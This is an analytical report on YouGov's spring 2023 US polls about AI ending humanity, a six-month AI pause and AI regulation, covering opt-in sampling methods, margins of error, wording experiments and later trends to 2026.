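# YouGov's US polls on AI extinction, an AI pause and AI regulation, April to June 2023

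## The four polls, the events around them and how YouGov samples

Between 3 April and 5 June 2023, the polling company YouGov ran four surveys on what Americans think of artificial intelligence (AI). It asked, among other things, whether AI might end the human race, whether some AI development should pause for six months, and whether government should regulate the technology. During those nine weeks, warnings about AI from people who build it became mainstream news. YouGov started polling online in Britain in 2000 and came to the United States in 2006.

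### Spring 2023 in date order

On 14 March OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4, a much more capable language model than the one ChatGPT launched with. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

YouGov ran its first poll on 3 April, twelve days after the letter. One of its three questions described the letter and quoted its signers' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Some readers objected that this could push respondents towards worry. YouGov responded to part of the criticism by changing the order and content of the questions, and ran a second poll from 7 to 11 April.

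On 1 May news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had left Google to speak freely about the technology's risks. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI. The third poll, which YouGov conducted with *The Economist*, ran from 20 to 23 May, and YouGov (2023) began its write-up with Altman's testimony. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and Altman signed it. YouGov's fourth poll began two days later and put the statement to respondents word for word.

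Both April polls therefore came before Hinton's exit, the Senate hearing and the CAIS statement. YouGov's write-up of the May poll does not report how many people worried about extinction, and neither do the published questions of the June poll, so what YouGov published does not show whether those three events changed that worry. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024, includes eight more US surveys from the same nine weeks, but their questions differ too much from YouGov's to extend its series.

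| Poll | Dates (2023) | Sample | Population | Topics | Reported margin of error | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April poll | 3 April | 20,810 | US adults | AI overtaking human intelligence; a six-month pause; AI ending the human race | None given | 46% very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
| 7–11 April poll | 7–11 April | 1,000 | US adult citizens | Human extinction in general; nine possible causes, AI among them; a pause, in three wordings | About 3% | 46% very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
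| May poll | 20–23 May | 1,500 | US adult citizens | Regulation of AI; use of AI tools; effects of AI text generators on society | About 3% | 72% want AI somewhat or heavily regulated |
| June poll | 1–5 June | 2,000 | US adult citizens | Effects of AI on society; jobs; schools; AI images; the CAIS statement; a pause | ±2.6% | 55% agree with the CAIS statement |

YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) prints 16 questions from the June poll and notes that 45 more went unreported, which the table does not show. Outsiders cannot check whether any of those came just before the questions on extinction and the pause, where they could have influenced the answers. This matters because YouGov had redesigned its April survey to address that kind of influence.

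### How YouGov builds a sample

YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys, rather than at random from the population. Any adult living in the United States can join. According to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024), members earn 500 to 1,000 points for a short survey and can exchange 25,000 points for a $15 gift card. YouGov decides which members to invite to each survey, according to its *Methodology*.

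For the last three polls, YouGov used sample matching to choose volunteers who together resemble the country (YouGov 2024). The company first draws a random sample of people from the American Community Survey, a very large survey by the US Census Bureau. It never contacts these people, but uses them as a template. If the sample includes a 52-year-old white man in Ohio with no college degree, the algorithm finds the panel member most like him. For each characteristic, it measures how far apart the two people are and multiplies that distance by a weight for the characteristic's importance. It then adds up the results and selects the panel member with the smallest total.

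Matching leaves some imbalance, which weighting is meant to remove. Respondents from groups that are underrepresented in the sample count for more than one person, and those from overrepresented groups count for less. In the last three polls, YouGov weighted by gender, age, race, education, voter registration, turnout and vote in the 2020 presidential election, and party identification. For party identification, it used answers that panel members had given about a year earlier. YouGov explained in a 2016 defence of its methods that party loyalty shifts, so forcing current answers to fit an old benchmark would erase real change. In the June poll, the weights ran from 0.081 to 5.744, so the respondent with the lowest weight counted for about a twelfth of an average respondent, and the one with the highest counted for nearly six.

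The 3 April poll, the largest of the four, was probably weighted on fewer variables than the others. It has the form of YouGov's Daily Questions, sets of three topical questions that the company puts to many panel members on most weekdays. YouGov's current description of that format lists only age, gender, race, education and political party as weighting variables, not past vote. The comparison assumes that YouGov used the same variables in 2023.

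YouGov's method depends on an assumption that statisticians call ignorability, which is that people who joined the panel would give the same answers, on average, as people who did not join but share their age, race, education, vote and so on. YouGov considers this plausible in most cases because it matches on so many characteristics. It concedes that it cannot match on some, such as computer use, because the panel contains no one without experience of computers. This matters for a poll about AI because, in the 7–11 April poll, frequent users of AI tools were more worried about extinction than people who never used them. A panel with too many frequent users would therefore overstate the national level of worry. It is hard to say whether YouGov's panel had too many in 2023.

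### What the margin of error covers

A margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling is expected to move a result, usually at 95% confidence. Imagine drawing many random samples of the same size from the same population. About 95 in 100 of them would give a figure within the margin of the true one. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share *p*, the margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

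The margin of error is widest when *p* is one half, and pollsters usually report that maximum. It is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people, 2.2 for 2,000 and 0.7 for 20,810.

Weighting widens the margin of error, because a sample in which a few people count for a lot behaves like a smaller one. A common approximation multiplies the margin by the square root of one plus the variance of the weights (when their mean is 1). The June poll's weights had a standard deviation of 0.627, so the factor is about 1.18, which raises the margin from 2.2 points to the ±2.6 that YouGov reported. The "approximately 3%" for the 7–11 April poll looks like the figure before any such adjustment. With weights as uneven as June's, it would be 3.7, close to the ±4% that YouGov's methodology page now gives as typical for 1,000 people. Smaller groups have wider margins still. About 333 people in the 7–11 April poll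 saw each of the three wordings of the pause question, so the margin for each wording is five or six points.

YouGov says the margin of error describes sampling variability only. It doesn't cover the effects of question wording, insincere answers, or differences between people who take surveys and people who don't. The last of these is selection error, which a bigger sample doesn't reduce. Suppose 40% of Americans hold some view but 43% of YouGov's panel do, even after weighting. A poll of 1,000 panel members would typically give a range of about 40% to 46%, which just includes the true figure. A poll of 20,810 would seem much more precise, with a range of about 42.3% to 43.7%, but would exclude the true figure.

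This has happened with real surveys. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared surveys from the first half of 2021 with official counts of COVID-19 vaccinations. One survey, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week and by May overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. A far smaller survey by the polling firm Ipsos was very accurate, according to Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA*.

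The matching 46% in the two April polls is good evidence that redesigning the questions made little difference. But it cannot show that the panel resembles the country, because both samples came from the same panel and would share its faults.

Pollsters disagree about whether an opt-in poll should carry a margin of error, since the formula assumes random selection. Their professional body, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), called the practice "misleading" in its 2010 *AAPOR Report on Online Panels*. Its later guidance (AAPOR, 2016) lists the simple random sample formula among four common ways to express the precision of such polls. The pollster Gary Langer (2026), who works only with random samples, presented the 2010 passage again at the association's conference this May. YouGov's ±3% is best read as the minimum uncertainty in its results.

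### How far to trust opt-in panels

Much of the evidence against opt-in samples comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US research organisation that recruits its own panel by mailing invitations to randomly chosen addresses. In summer 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults in six online samples, three opt-in and three from randomly recruited panels. It then compared the answers with 28 benchmark figures, mostly from government data. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the others. Among opt-in respondents aged 18 to 29, the average error was 11.2 points.

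The errors varied by age. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* shows that opt-in estimates for people aged 65 and over were off by only 2.6 points, nearly as good as those from random panels. Pew's explanation is "bogus respondents", people who click through a survey for the reward and often say yes to everything. Some 6% to 9% of the opt-in samples claimed to have received at least three of four government benefits in the past year, while the true share is 0.1%. Many of these people also claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because they expect that to qualify them for more surveys. Pew suggests they may also have picked recent birth years because those were at the top of the drop-down menu. Weighting cannot correct for false ages because it treats the stated age as true, so if a sample has too few young adults, someone who falsely claims to be 22 gets extra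 weight.

Pew did not name the companies it tested, so the study is not a direct assessment of YouGov. All three opt-in samples also used simple quotas for age, gender, race and education, a cruder method than matching.

Two later cases do concern YouGov directly. In December 2023 an Economist/YouGov poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to its random panel a month later and got 3%, as Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) recounts. Douglas Rivers, YouGov's chief scientist, told Undark that his staff had relaxed the quality checks for people under 30 to fill the sample, and that about half of that group should have been excluded. In March 2026 YouGov apologised for a 2024 survey that had suggested a rise in churchgoing in England and Wales, especially among the young. It had found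 enough fraudulent respondents to shift the main result by a few points, and admitted that it had not applied its anti-fraud measures properly. The Bible Society, which had commissioned the survey, withdrew its report.

Better screening only partly solves the problem of bogus respondents. In a Pew study, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) included questions that respondents should truthfully answer no, such as whether they had visited the International Space Station. Ten per cent said they had. Removing everyone who failed any of these questions cut the tendency to choose whichever answer came first from 7 points to 3. Mercer's sample came from an online marketplace that pools respondents from many suppliers. YouGov runs its own panel and can follow a member's answers over years, so its rate of false answers may well be lower.

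YouGov's broader defence is that random polling is no longer really random. Rivers told Undark that a good response rate is now around 2%, and that "sprinkling a little bit of randomness at the initial stage" does not turn the few who answer into a random sample. He also points to the firm's record in elections, where polls can be checked against results. Langer finds that test unconvincing because most surveys cover subjects that are never put to a vote. Pew's own work gives Rivers some support. In a 2016 comparison of nine opt-in samples with Pew's panel, YouGov, listed as "Vendor I", performed best on average, ahead of Pew. In the 2021 study, all three random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples came within 3.

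The two camps disagree less about polls like those of spring 2023 than the argument suggests. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, from May 2026, says that opt-in and random polls may give similar results when the aim is to measure what all adults think about a topic. Problems arise with young adults and with rare beliefs or behaviour. A worry that nearly half the sample reports is not rare, so the national totals in the AI polls are fairly safe from this fault, though the figures for adults under 30 are less so. It is also hard to interpret the answers of the one respondent in ten who, in the 7–11 April poll, was concerned about all nine listed causes of extinction, including alien invasion. Some of these respondents may be anxious people, while others may have answered just to earn points.

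## How many Americans worried that AI would end humanity

YouGov measured worry about extinction with one question, the last of three it asked on 3 April. It asked adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race on ...". YouGov (2023) reported that 19% of the 20,810 adults were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not at all concerned, while 13% were not sure. In total, 46% were concerned, most of them only somewhat, and 40% were unconcerned.

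### The redesigned April poll

For the 7–11 April poll, YouGov dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the question about a pause, which mentioned "profound risks", to after the questions on extinction. The poll began instead with human extinction from any cause, asking how likely it was within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years and how concerned people were about it.

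YouGov then asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of human extinction. It drew the list from several sources, including an earlier poll in which people had named causes in their own words. Respondents first said how likely AI was to end humanity, and YouGov asked about their concern only if they did not answer "impossible". YouGov also interviewed adult citizens rather than all adults, a small change because the two groups largely overlap.

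This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again totaling 46%. That is a share of all respondents, including the 10% who thought it impossible for AI to end humanity and weren't asked about concern, so the screening question did not inflate the result. Among those who were asked, about 51% were very or somewhat concerned. Conjointly, another survey company, asked the same question and got similar results.

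The total held steady, but some of YouGov's changes to the poll may have cancelled each other out. Removing the earlier mention of the letter should have lowered concern, while asking several questions about the end of the human race could have raised it by getting people to think about the subject. YouGov made all the changes at once, so its results don't show the effect of each one. With only 1,000 respondents, the poll could also have missed a real shift of about three points.

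The redesign also kept the question's wording. A commenter under *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this wording probably biased the answers. The question does describe one alarming possibility without giving any reason to doubt it. The screening question partly addresses this objection, since it let doubters reject the premise and only one in ten respondents did.

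### Other threats, and who worried most

AI came fifth of the nine causes. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66% of respondents, a pandemic 53% and climate change 52%. AI ranked above an act of God (42%), an asteroid impact (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%).

Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Little of this gap is specific to AI, since 62% of the younger group and 29% of the older group were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. The gap was about as wide for climate change, asteroids, aliens, acts of God and infertility, though there was none for nuclear weapons or world war. Thirty percent of the younger group thought the end of the human race was at least somewhat likely within ten years, compared with 13% of the older group. The two groups differed more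 in concern than in these estimates of likelihood, so young adults also seem to mind the prospect more. Opt-in panels are least reliable for young adults, so the 60% is less certain than the national figure.

People who used AI tools somewhat or very often were more likely to be concerned about AI causing human extinction (63%) than people who never used them (37%). The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users were not more fearful of everything. Age probably explains some of the difference. In March 2024, YouGov found that adults under 45 were more likely than older people to have used each type of AI tool it asked about.

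The pattern continued in late 2024. Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a YouGov survey from that period in which 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. Ignorance of AI is therefore a poor explanation for the worry, although people's ratings of their own knowledge are a weak measure of what they know.

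### Does the conjunction fallacy explain the answers?

When YouGov asked about extinction before naming any cause, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned. More were later concerned about extinction by AI, and far more about extinction by nuclear weapons. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Extinction from any cause includes extinction by AI, so it must be at least as likely.

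For AI alone, the gap is three points, which could be due to chance. The other causes give much stronger evidence of inconsistent answers. Since 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity but only 43% about humanity ending at all, at least 23% must have reported the specific concern without the general one. Only 17% were unconcerned about all nine causes, so 83% were concerned about at least one. At least 40% of respondents therefore gave answers that look inconsistent in this way.

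These answers may not be mistakes, though, because the conjunction fallacy is an error about probability and YouGov asked about concern. Someone may calmly accept that humanity will die out one day and still be alarmed by a nuclear war that could happen next year. The wording around the general question encouraged people to think that far ahead, since it appeared with questions about periods of up to a million years.

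The order of the questions could also explain the pattern. People had already answered several questions about how humanity might end before they reached the one on AI, and some might have answered the general question differently if YouGov had asked it again. A split-ballot experiment, which gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a questionnaire, could test this by putting the general question first for half the respondents and last for the other half. YouGov ran such an experiment on the wording of the pause question but reported none on the order of these questions.

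Two later surveys show a similar oddity. In one, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In the other, from spring 2026, 45% were concerned that AI would, even though any concern about AI is also a concern about a technology. Different people answered the two surveys, and a four-point gap between samples of YouGov's usual size could be due to chance.

YouGov's explanation is possible, but its data do not establish it. The data do show that many people who report no concern about extinction in general then report concern about a named danger. The 46% figure comes from a question about AI, and a general question might not have revealed the same worry.

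### Concern, likelihood and daily worry

People's concern about a threat did not always match how likely they thought it was. In the 7–11 April poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, 44% thought this at least somewhat likely and 46% were concerned, but AI ranked seventh of the nine threats in likelihood and fifth in concern.

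Answers about likelihood depend heavily on the time period. Only 18% of respondents thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, from any cause, but 51% thought so for the next thousand years. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans that April about AI causing extinction within ten years, 66% thought it "not at all likely".

In June, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median (the middle answer) was 15%, and the mean was 26%. The mean was much higher than the median because some people gave very large estimates, which raise the mean but barely affect the median. All three figures are fair summaries, but a report that gave only the mean would leave a very different impression from one that gave only the most common answer.

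Public First, a polling company, got a median of 1% with its own version of the question. The gap between the 1% and 15% medians suggests that many people have no settled number in mind and their answers depend a good deal on how the pollster asks.

This is consistent with the 46%, because a person who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably be concerned when the outcome would be the death of everyone. The 46% therefore does not show how many Americans expected extinction. Polls in 2026 found the same gap between concern and expectation. In April, 45% of YouGov's respondents said they were concerned about extinction by AI. In a poll for the magazine The Argument that ended in early June, about a quarter of voters called it likely.

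Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives. The answers hardly changed between its April and June surveys, although the warnings of May 2023 came between the two.

### Was spring 2023 a peak?

YouGov's known polls cannot show whether public fear of extinction from AI peaked in May 2023, though that spring has a reputation as the high point. After 11 April, the next known reading is from 20 November, when YouGov (2023) found 43% of adults concerned. YouGov may have asked the question in between, since it left 45 questions from the June poll unreported and surveyed workers about AI and jobs in July. Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac University both polled Americans on AI in May 2023, but they asked different questions, so their results cannot replace the missing readings. The best evidence for those weeks is the steady level of daily worry in Rethink Priorities'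 surveys. It counts against a sudden surge, though worrying about AI from day to day is not the same as being concerned about extinction.

YouGov later repeated its own question often enough to show a trend. The 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025) and the last from YouGov (2026).

| Interviews | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
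| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 39% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, then rose by nine points by spring 2026. Both changes are too large to be chance, although many of the changes between consecutive polls are small enough to be. In November 2023, 47% of Americans were unconcerned and 43% were concerned. By April 2026 the concerned led by 45% to 38%, a slightly wider lead than in April 2023.

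The context of the question changed over these years, though its wording stayed almost the same. In the 2026 survey it was the thirtieth published question, after a list of possible harms from AI, such as deepfakes and harmful weapons, and directly after a question on whether people trusted military leaders or AI systems more with decisions about deadly force. YouGov had redesigned its April 2023 poll to avoid this kind of lead-in, so the 45% may be a little high in comparison. YouGov's 2024 and 2025 surveys also asked a wide range of questions about AI, so the change in context casts less doubt on the recovery since 2024.

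Pew Research Center (2026) has for several years asked its randomly recruited panel a broader question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% in every later reading, including June 2026. Pew's question is not about extinction, but the results suggest that the public's general unease about AI grew around the spring of 2023 and has persisted.

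Other polls on AI and human extinction do not belong in YouGov's series because their wording differs. A Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025 found 53%, which would look like a sudden jump in the table. Two months earlier, YouGov (2025) had asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and only 16% chose robots or AI, against 55% for nuclear war. Someone worried about AI could easily have used all three choices on other causes, so the 16% does not show that concern collapsed. AI still came fifth, as it had in April 2023.

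### The liberal shift of 2026

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, most clearly challenges the idea that concern peaked in 2023. Concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

The 2023 figures fit November's national total of 43% better than April's 46%. If they came from an April poll, people who were neither liberal nor conservative must have been more worried than both liberals and conservatives. Starting from April or November makes little difference to a 19-point rise.

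By a rough estimate, the national total may have passed its 2023 level. Liberals are about a quarter of US adults and conservatives somewhat more than a third. If everyone else had stayed at the previous spring's 45%, the total in September would have been about 49%, the highest in the series.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Two current employees publicly backed some of his claims, Fortune (2026) reported. One of them, the alignment science lead Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

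These warnings may have raised concern further, and any interviews YouGov held after 8 September could reflect a short-lived reaction to the news. The warnings cannot explain the earlier recovery, since concern had already returned to 45% five months before. The political divide also seems to predate the resignation. In YouGov's earlier survey about "a technology" ending humanity, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

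Polls taken after the resignation found a similar divide using different questions. Public First interviewed 2,064 adults for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it "almost certain". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) puts the total at 70% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Donald Trump's voters. It also notes that Trump has played down such fears, which may have kept some of his supporters from worrying more.

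In an Economist/YouGov poll a few days later, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. That is far higher than any figure in YouGov's series, but much of the gap may come from the wording, because something can threaten human survival without ending the human race.

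## Support for a pause, for regulation and for the extinction statement

On 3 April, 69% of YouGov's respondents supported an AI pause and 13% opposed one. Before asking the question, YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter, and quoted the signers' fear of "profound risks". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". According to YouGov (2023), 41% strongly supported it, 28% somewhat supported it, 9% somewhat opposed it, 4% strongly opposed it and 18% were unsure.

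Respondents learned from the letter wording that many prominent people wanted a pause, and why, but not that anyone disagreed. Some of the 69% may have been deferring to the signers or reacting to the word "risks". YouGov acknowledged that the wording might have influenced the result and tested this in its next poll.

### The split-ballot experiment

In the 7–11 April poll, YouGov randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the question. With the bare wording, which gave no arguments from either side, 57% supported the pause and 22% opposed it. With the letter wording, which repeated the text of 3 April, 61% were in support and 19% opposed. The balanced wording added the critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could have enormous benefits, and 60% were in support and 20% opposed.

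YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have "little effect here", at least for the versions it tested. The size of the groups limits how much weight that conclusion can bear. For two random groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people with support levels *p*₁ and *p*₂, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

With 333 people in each group and support of 57% and 61%, the margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 percentage points. Weights as uneven as those in the June poll would raise it to almost nine. The four-point gap is well within that margin, so it could be due to chance. It is also compatible with a real effect of 11 points, which would be large enough to matter. YouGov would have needed about 2,400 people per group, roughly seven times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point effect.

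The experiment therefore rules out a very large wording effect but not a moderate one. It more firmly supports the claim that most people backed a pause even when they heard no arguments for it. With that wording, 57% backed a pause, and the low end of the margin of error is still just above half.

The balanced wording still gave the letter more authority than its opponents, because it described the signers as more than 1,000 technology leaders and the opponents only as "critics". All three groups had also already answered questions about how humanity might end. If those questions made people more favourable to a pause, they did so in every group, so comparing the groups would not show the effect.

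### The fall from 69% to 61%

Support for a pause fell by eight points between the two April polls that used the letter's wording, although the question was identical. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second poll's sample of 333 people, because the first sample was much larger. The margin of error on the difference is a little over five points, or about six allowing for uneven weighting, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Most of the shift was towards opposition, which rose from 13% to 19%.

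YouGov noted that it ran the first poll shortly after the letter appeared. By the second poll, the letter was 16 to 20 days old and its critics had had more time to respond. But the two polls were only a few days apart, and concern about extinction did not fall between them.

In the second poll, the pause question also came after the questions on extinction rather than before them. Support for a pause fell, although talk of extinction might be expected to increase it. People who had just been thinking about nuclear war and pandemics may have found AI less pressing by comparison.

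The change from all adults to adult citizens can explain only part of the drop. Non-citizens are fewer than one in ten US adults, so even if all of them supported a pause, including them would raise 61% to at most about 65%. The first poll probably also used fewer weighting variables, and the people who answer YouGov's short daily polls may differ from those who complete longer surveys. It is not possible to tell from YouGov's data which of these differences mattered. The 69% is best treated as unusually high, since no later YouGov poll that spring came close to it.

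### Before and after the warnings of May

YouGov used the bare wording again in June, after Hinton left Google, Altman testified to Congress and CAIS published its statement. Support was 56% and opposition 20%, almost the same as April's 57% and 22%. Strong supporters (30%) outnumbered strong opponents (7%), and 23% were unsure.

The context was similar too, because YouGov asked about the pause right after the CAIS statement in June and after the list of extinction threats in April. Only about 333 people answered the bare wording in April, so a real change of five or six points could go undetected. The comparison is still evidence against a surge in support during the weeks when the warnings were most prominent.

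Rethink Priorities (2023) found less support when it asked its own version of the question later in April. It estimated that 51% of US adults would support a pause, 25% would oppose one, 20% would be neutral and 4% would answer "don't know". To reduce the pressure to agree, it referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and attributed the opposing view to "other technology leaders", which gave the two sides more equal standing.

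The neutral option probably explains part of the lower figure, because some people who lean slightly towards a pause will choose it if it is offered. The last column of the table shows support among people who took a side, leaving out neutral and unsure answers.

| Poll (2023) | Wording | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April poll | Letter | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
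| 7–11 April poll | Bare | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| 7–11 April poll | Letter | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| 7–11 April poll | Balanced | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Both sides, with a neutral option | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |
| June poll | Bare | 56% | 20% | 23% | 74% |

Rethink Priorities' figure is still the lowest on this measure, so the neutral option does not fully explain the difference. Its more even description of the two sides and its sample from Prolific, another opt-in platform, may also have contributed. Even so, supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one.

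Fear of extinction does not fully explain this support. Rethink Priorities found that people who thought AI might cause extinction within 50 years were more likely to back a pause, but so were people who expected AI to do more harm than good. Support was highest in the oldest age group, although YouGov found that older people were much less concerned about extinction. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause. Political party made little difference. In YouGov's experiment, frequent users of AI tools were at least as likely as other people to support a pause and more likely to oppose one, because far fewer of them were unsure.

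Rethink Priorities warned that some answers on such an unfamiliar subject may be "pseudo-opinions", views that people form on the spot because a pollster asks. YouGov did not specify in its question which kinds of development would stop, who would enforce the pause or what it might cost.

### Regulation

The May poll asked whether government should regulate AI heavily, somewhat or not at all. Thirty-five percent chose heavily, 37% somewhat and 8% not at all, while 20% were unsure. YouGov reported that 79% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans wanted some or heavy regulation. The national total was 72%, lower than either party's figure, so support must have been weaker among people who identify with neither party.

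Three months earlier, YouGov's *Regulation of Industries* (2023) had found that 58% wanted AI to be more regulated. YouGov asked in February whether regulation should change from its current level and in May what the level should be, so the 14-point difference does not show that support grew. Someone satisfied with existing rules would have answered "no change" in February but could have chosen "somewhat regulated" in May. In February, 16% chose "no change", enough to account for the whole gap if they all reasoned this way.

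YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026) repeated the February question in March 2026, again as part of a long list of industries, so the two results can be fairly compared. In the later poll, 79% wanted AI to be more regulated. YouGov has also asked about AI alone, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *AI* (2026).

| Question | Interviews | Much more regulated | Somewhat more regulated | Total |
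|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in a list of industries | 3–10 February 2023 | 33% | 25% | 58% |
| AI in a list of industries | 17–20 March 2026 | 59% | 20% | 79% |
| AI alone | 5–7 March 2025 | 41% | 30% | 71% |
| AI alone | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 48% | 27% | 75% |

The increase since 2023 is far larger than chance would explain, even though each respondent rated only some of the industries and just 874 people answered about AI in February 2023. All of the increase was in the share who wanted much more regulation. In 2023, firearms, pornography and pharmaceuticals each ranked above AI on that measure. By March 2026, AI ranked first, 15 points ahead of cryptocurrency. Over the same period, the share who were unsure about regulating AI fell from 16% to 8%.

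Results from the two versions of the question are not directly comparable. YouGov asked both within two weeks of each other in spring 2026, and 59% wanted much more regulation when AI was one of many industries listed, compared with only 48% when the survey was about AI. People may think AI needs more rules when they see it beside other businesses. Comparing the 58% from 2023 with the 75% from April 2026 would therefore understate the rise.

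Other pollsters have found large majorities for more regulation. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported that the share who thought government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. In a survey from February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65%, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought government had done "too little". Balara (2026) reported that in a Fox News poll of registered voters in May 2026, 40% called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and 37% very urgent.

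Support is harder to measure when the question describes a particular kind of regulation. In April 2023, 70% of Rethink Priorities' respondents favoured a federal agency for AI similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs and medical devices, and 21% did not. Monmouth University asked a very similar question in January and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. GPT-4 and the open letter came out between the two polls and may have changed some minds. But the pollsters drew their samples differently, so the 15-point gap does not reliably show how much opinion changed.

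### The extinction statement

In the June poll, YouGov asked whether people agreed with the CAIS statement, which says that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The question did not mention who had signed it. In total, 55% agreed (25% strongly and 30% somewhat), 18% disagreed and 27% were not sure. More people were unsure about this question than about the pause question that followed.

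Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults on 2 and 3 June whether they agreed with the same sentence. Jamie E and David_Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, reported that 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. Agreement was four points higher than in YouGov's poll, and disagreement was eight points higher. The most likely reason is that YouGov offered a "not sure" option, which many people chose, though the two samples also differed.

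People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and a sentence about preventing extinction is hard to reject. To check for some of this, Rethink Priorities asked people whether they agreed with the extinction statement and whether they supported it, and randomised whether the positive or negative answers came first. Support was 58%, almost the same as agreement, with 22% opposed. The result therefore doesn't depend on the word "agree", although both questions presented the statement without an opposing argument.

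People can agree with the CAIS statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority without supporting a particular policy. The statement proposes no law or pause, and it leaves open who should act and what they should give up. Someone who agrees with it could want more safety research but no new restrictions on companies. Jamie E and David_Moss pointed out that a person may also support measures that would reduce the risk while doubting that AI belongs in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war.

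In the June poll, 55% of respondents agreed with the extinction statement and 56% supported a pause. Based on these totals alone, as few as 11% could have done both. The real overlap is probably much larger, since Rethink Priorities found in April that people who expected extinction from AI were more likely to support a pause.

In YouGov's 2026 survey, more people were unsure about a specific policy than about AI regulation in general. Only 11% were unsure whether AI should be more or less regulated, but 30% were unsure about the next question, whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws. On that question, 31% were in favour and 40% were opposed, so neither side had a majority, despite broad agreement that AI needs more regulation.

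### Slowing AI in 2026

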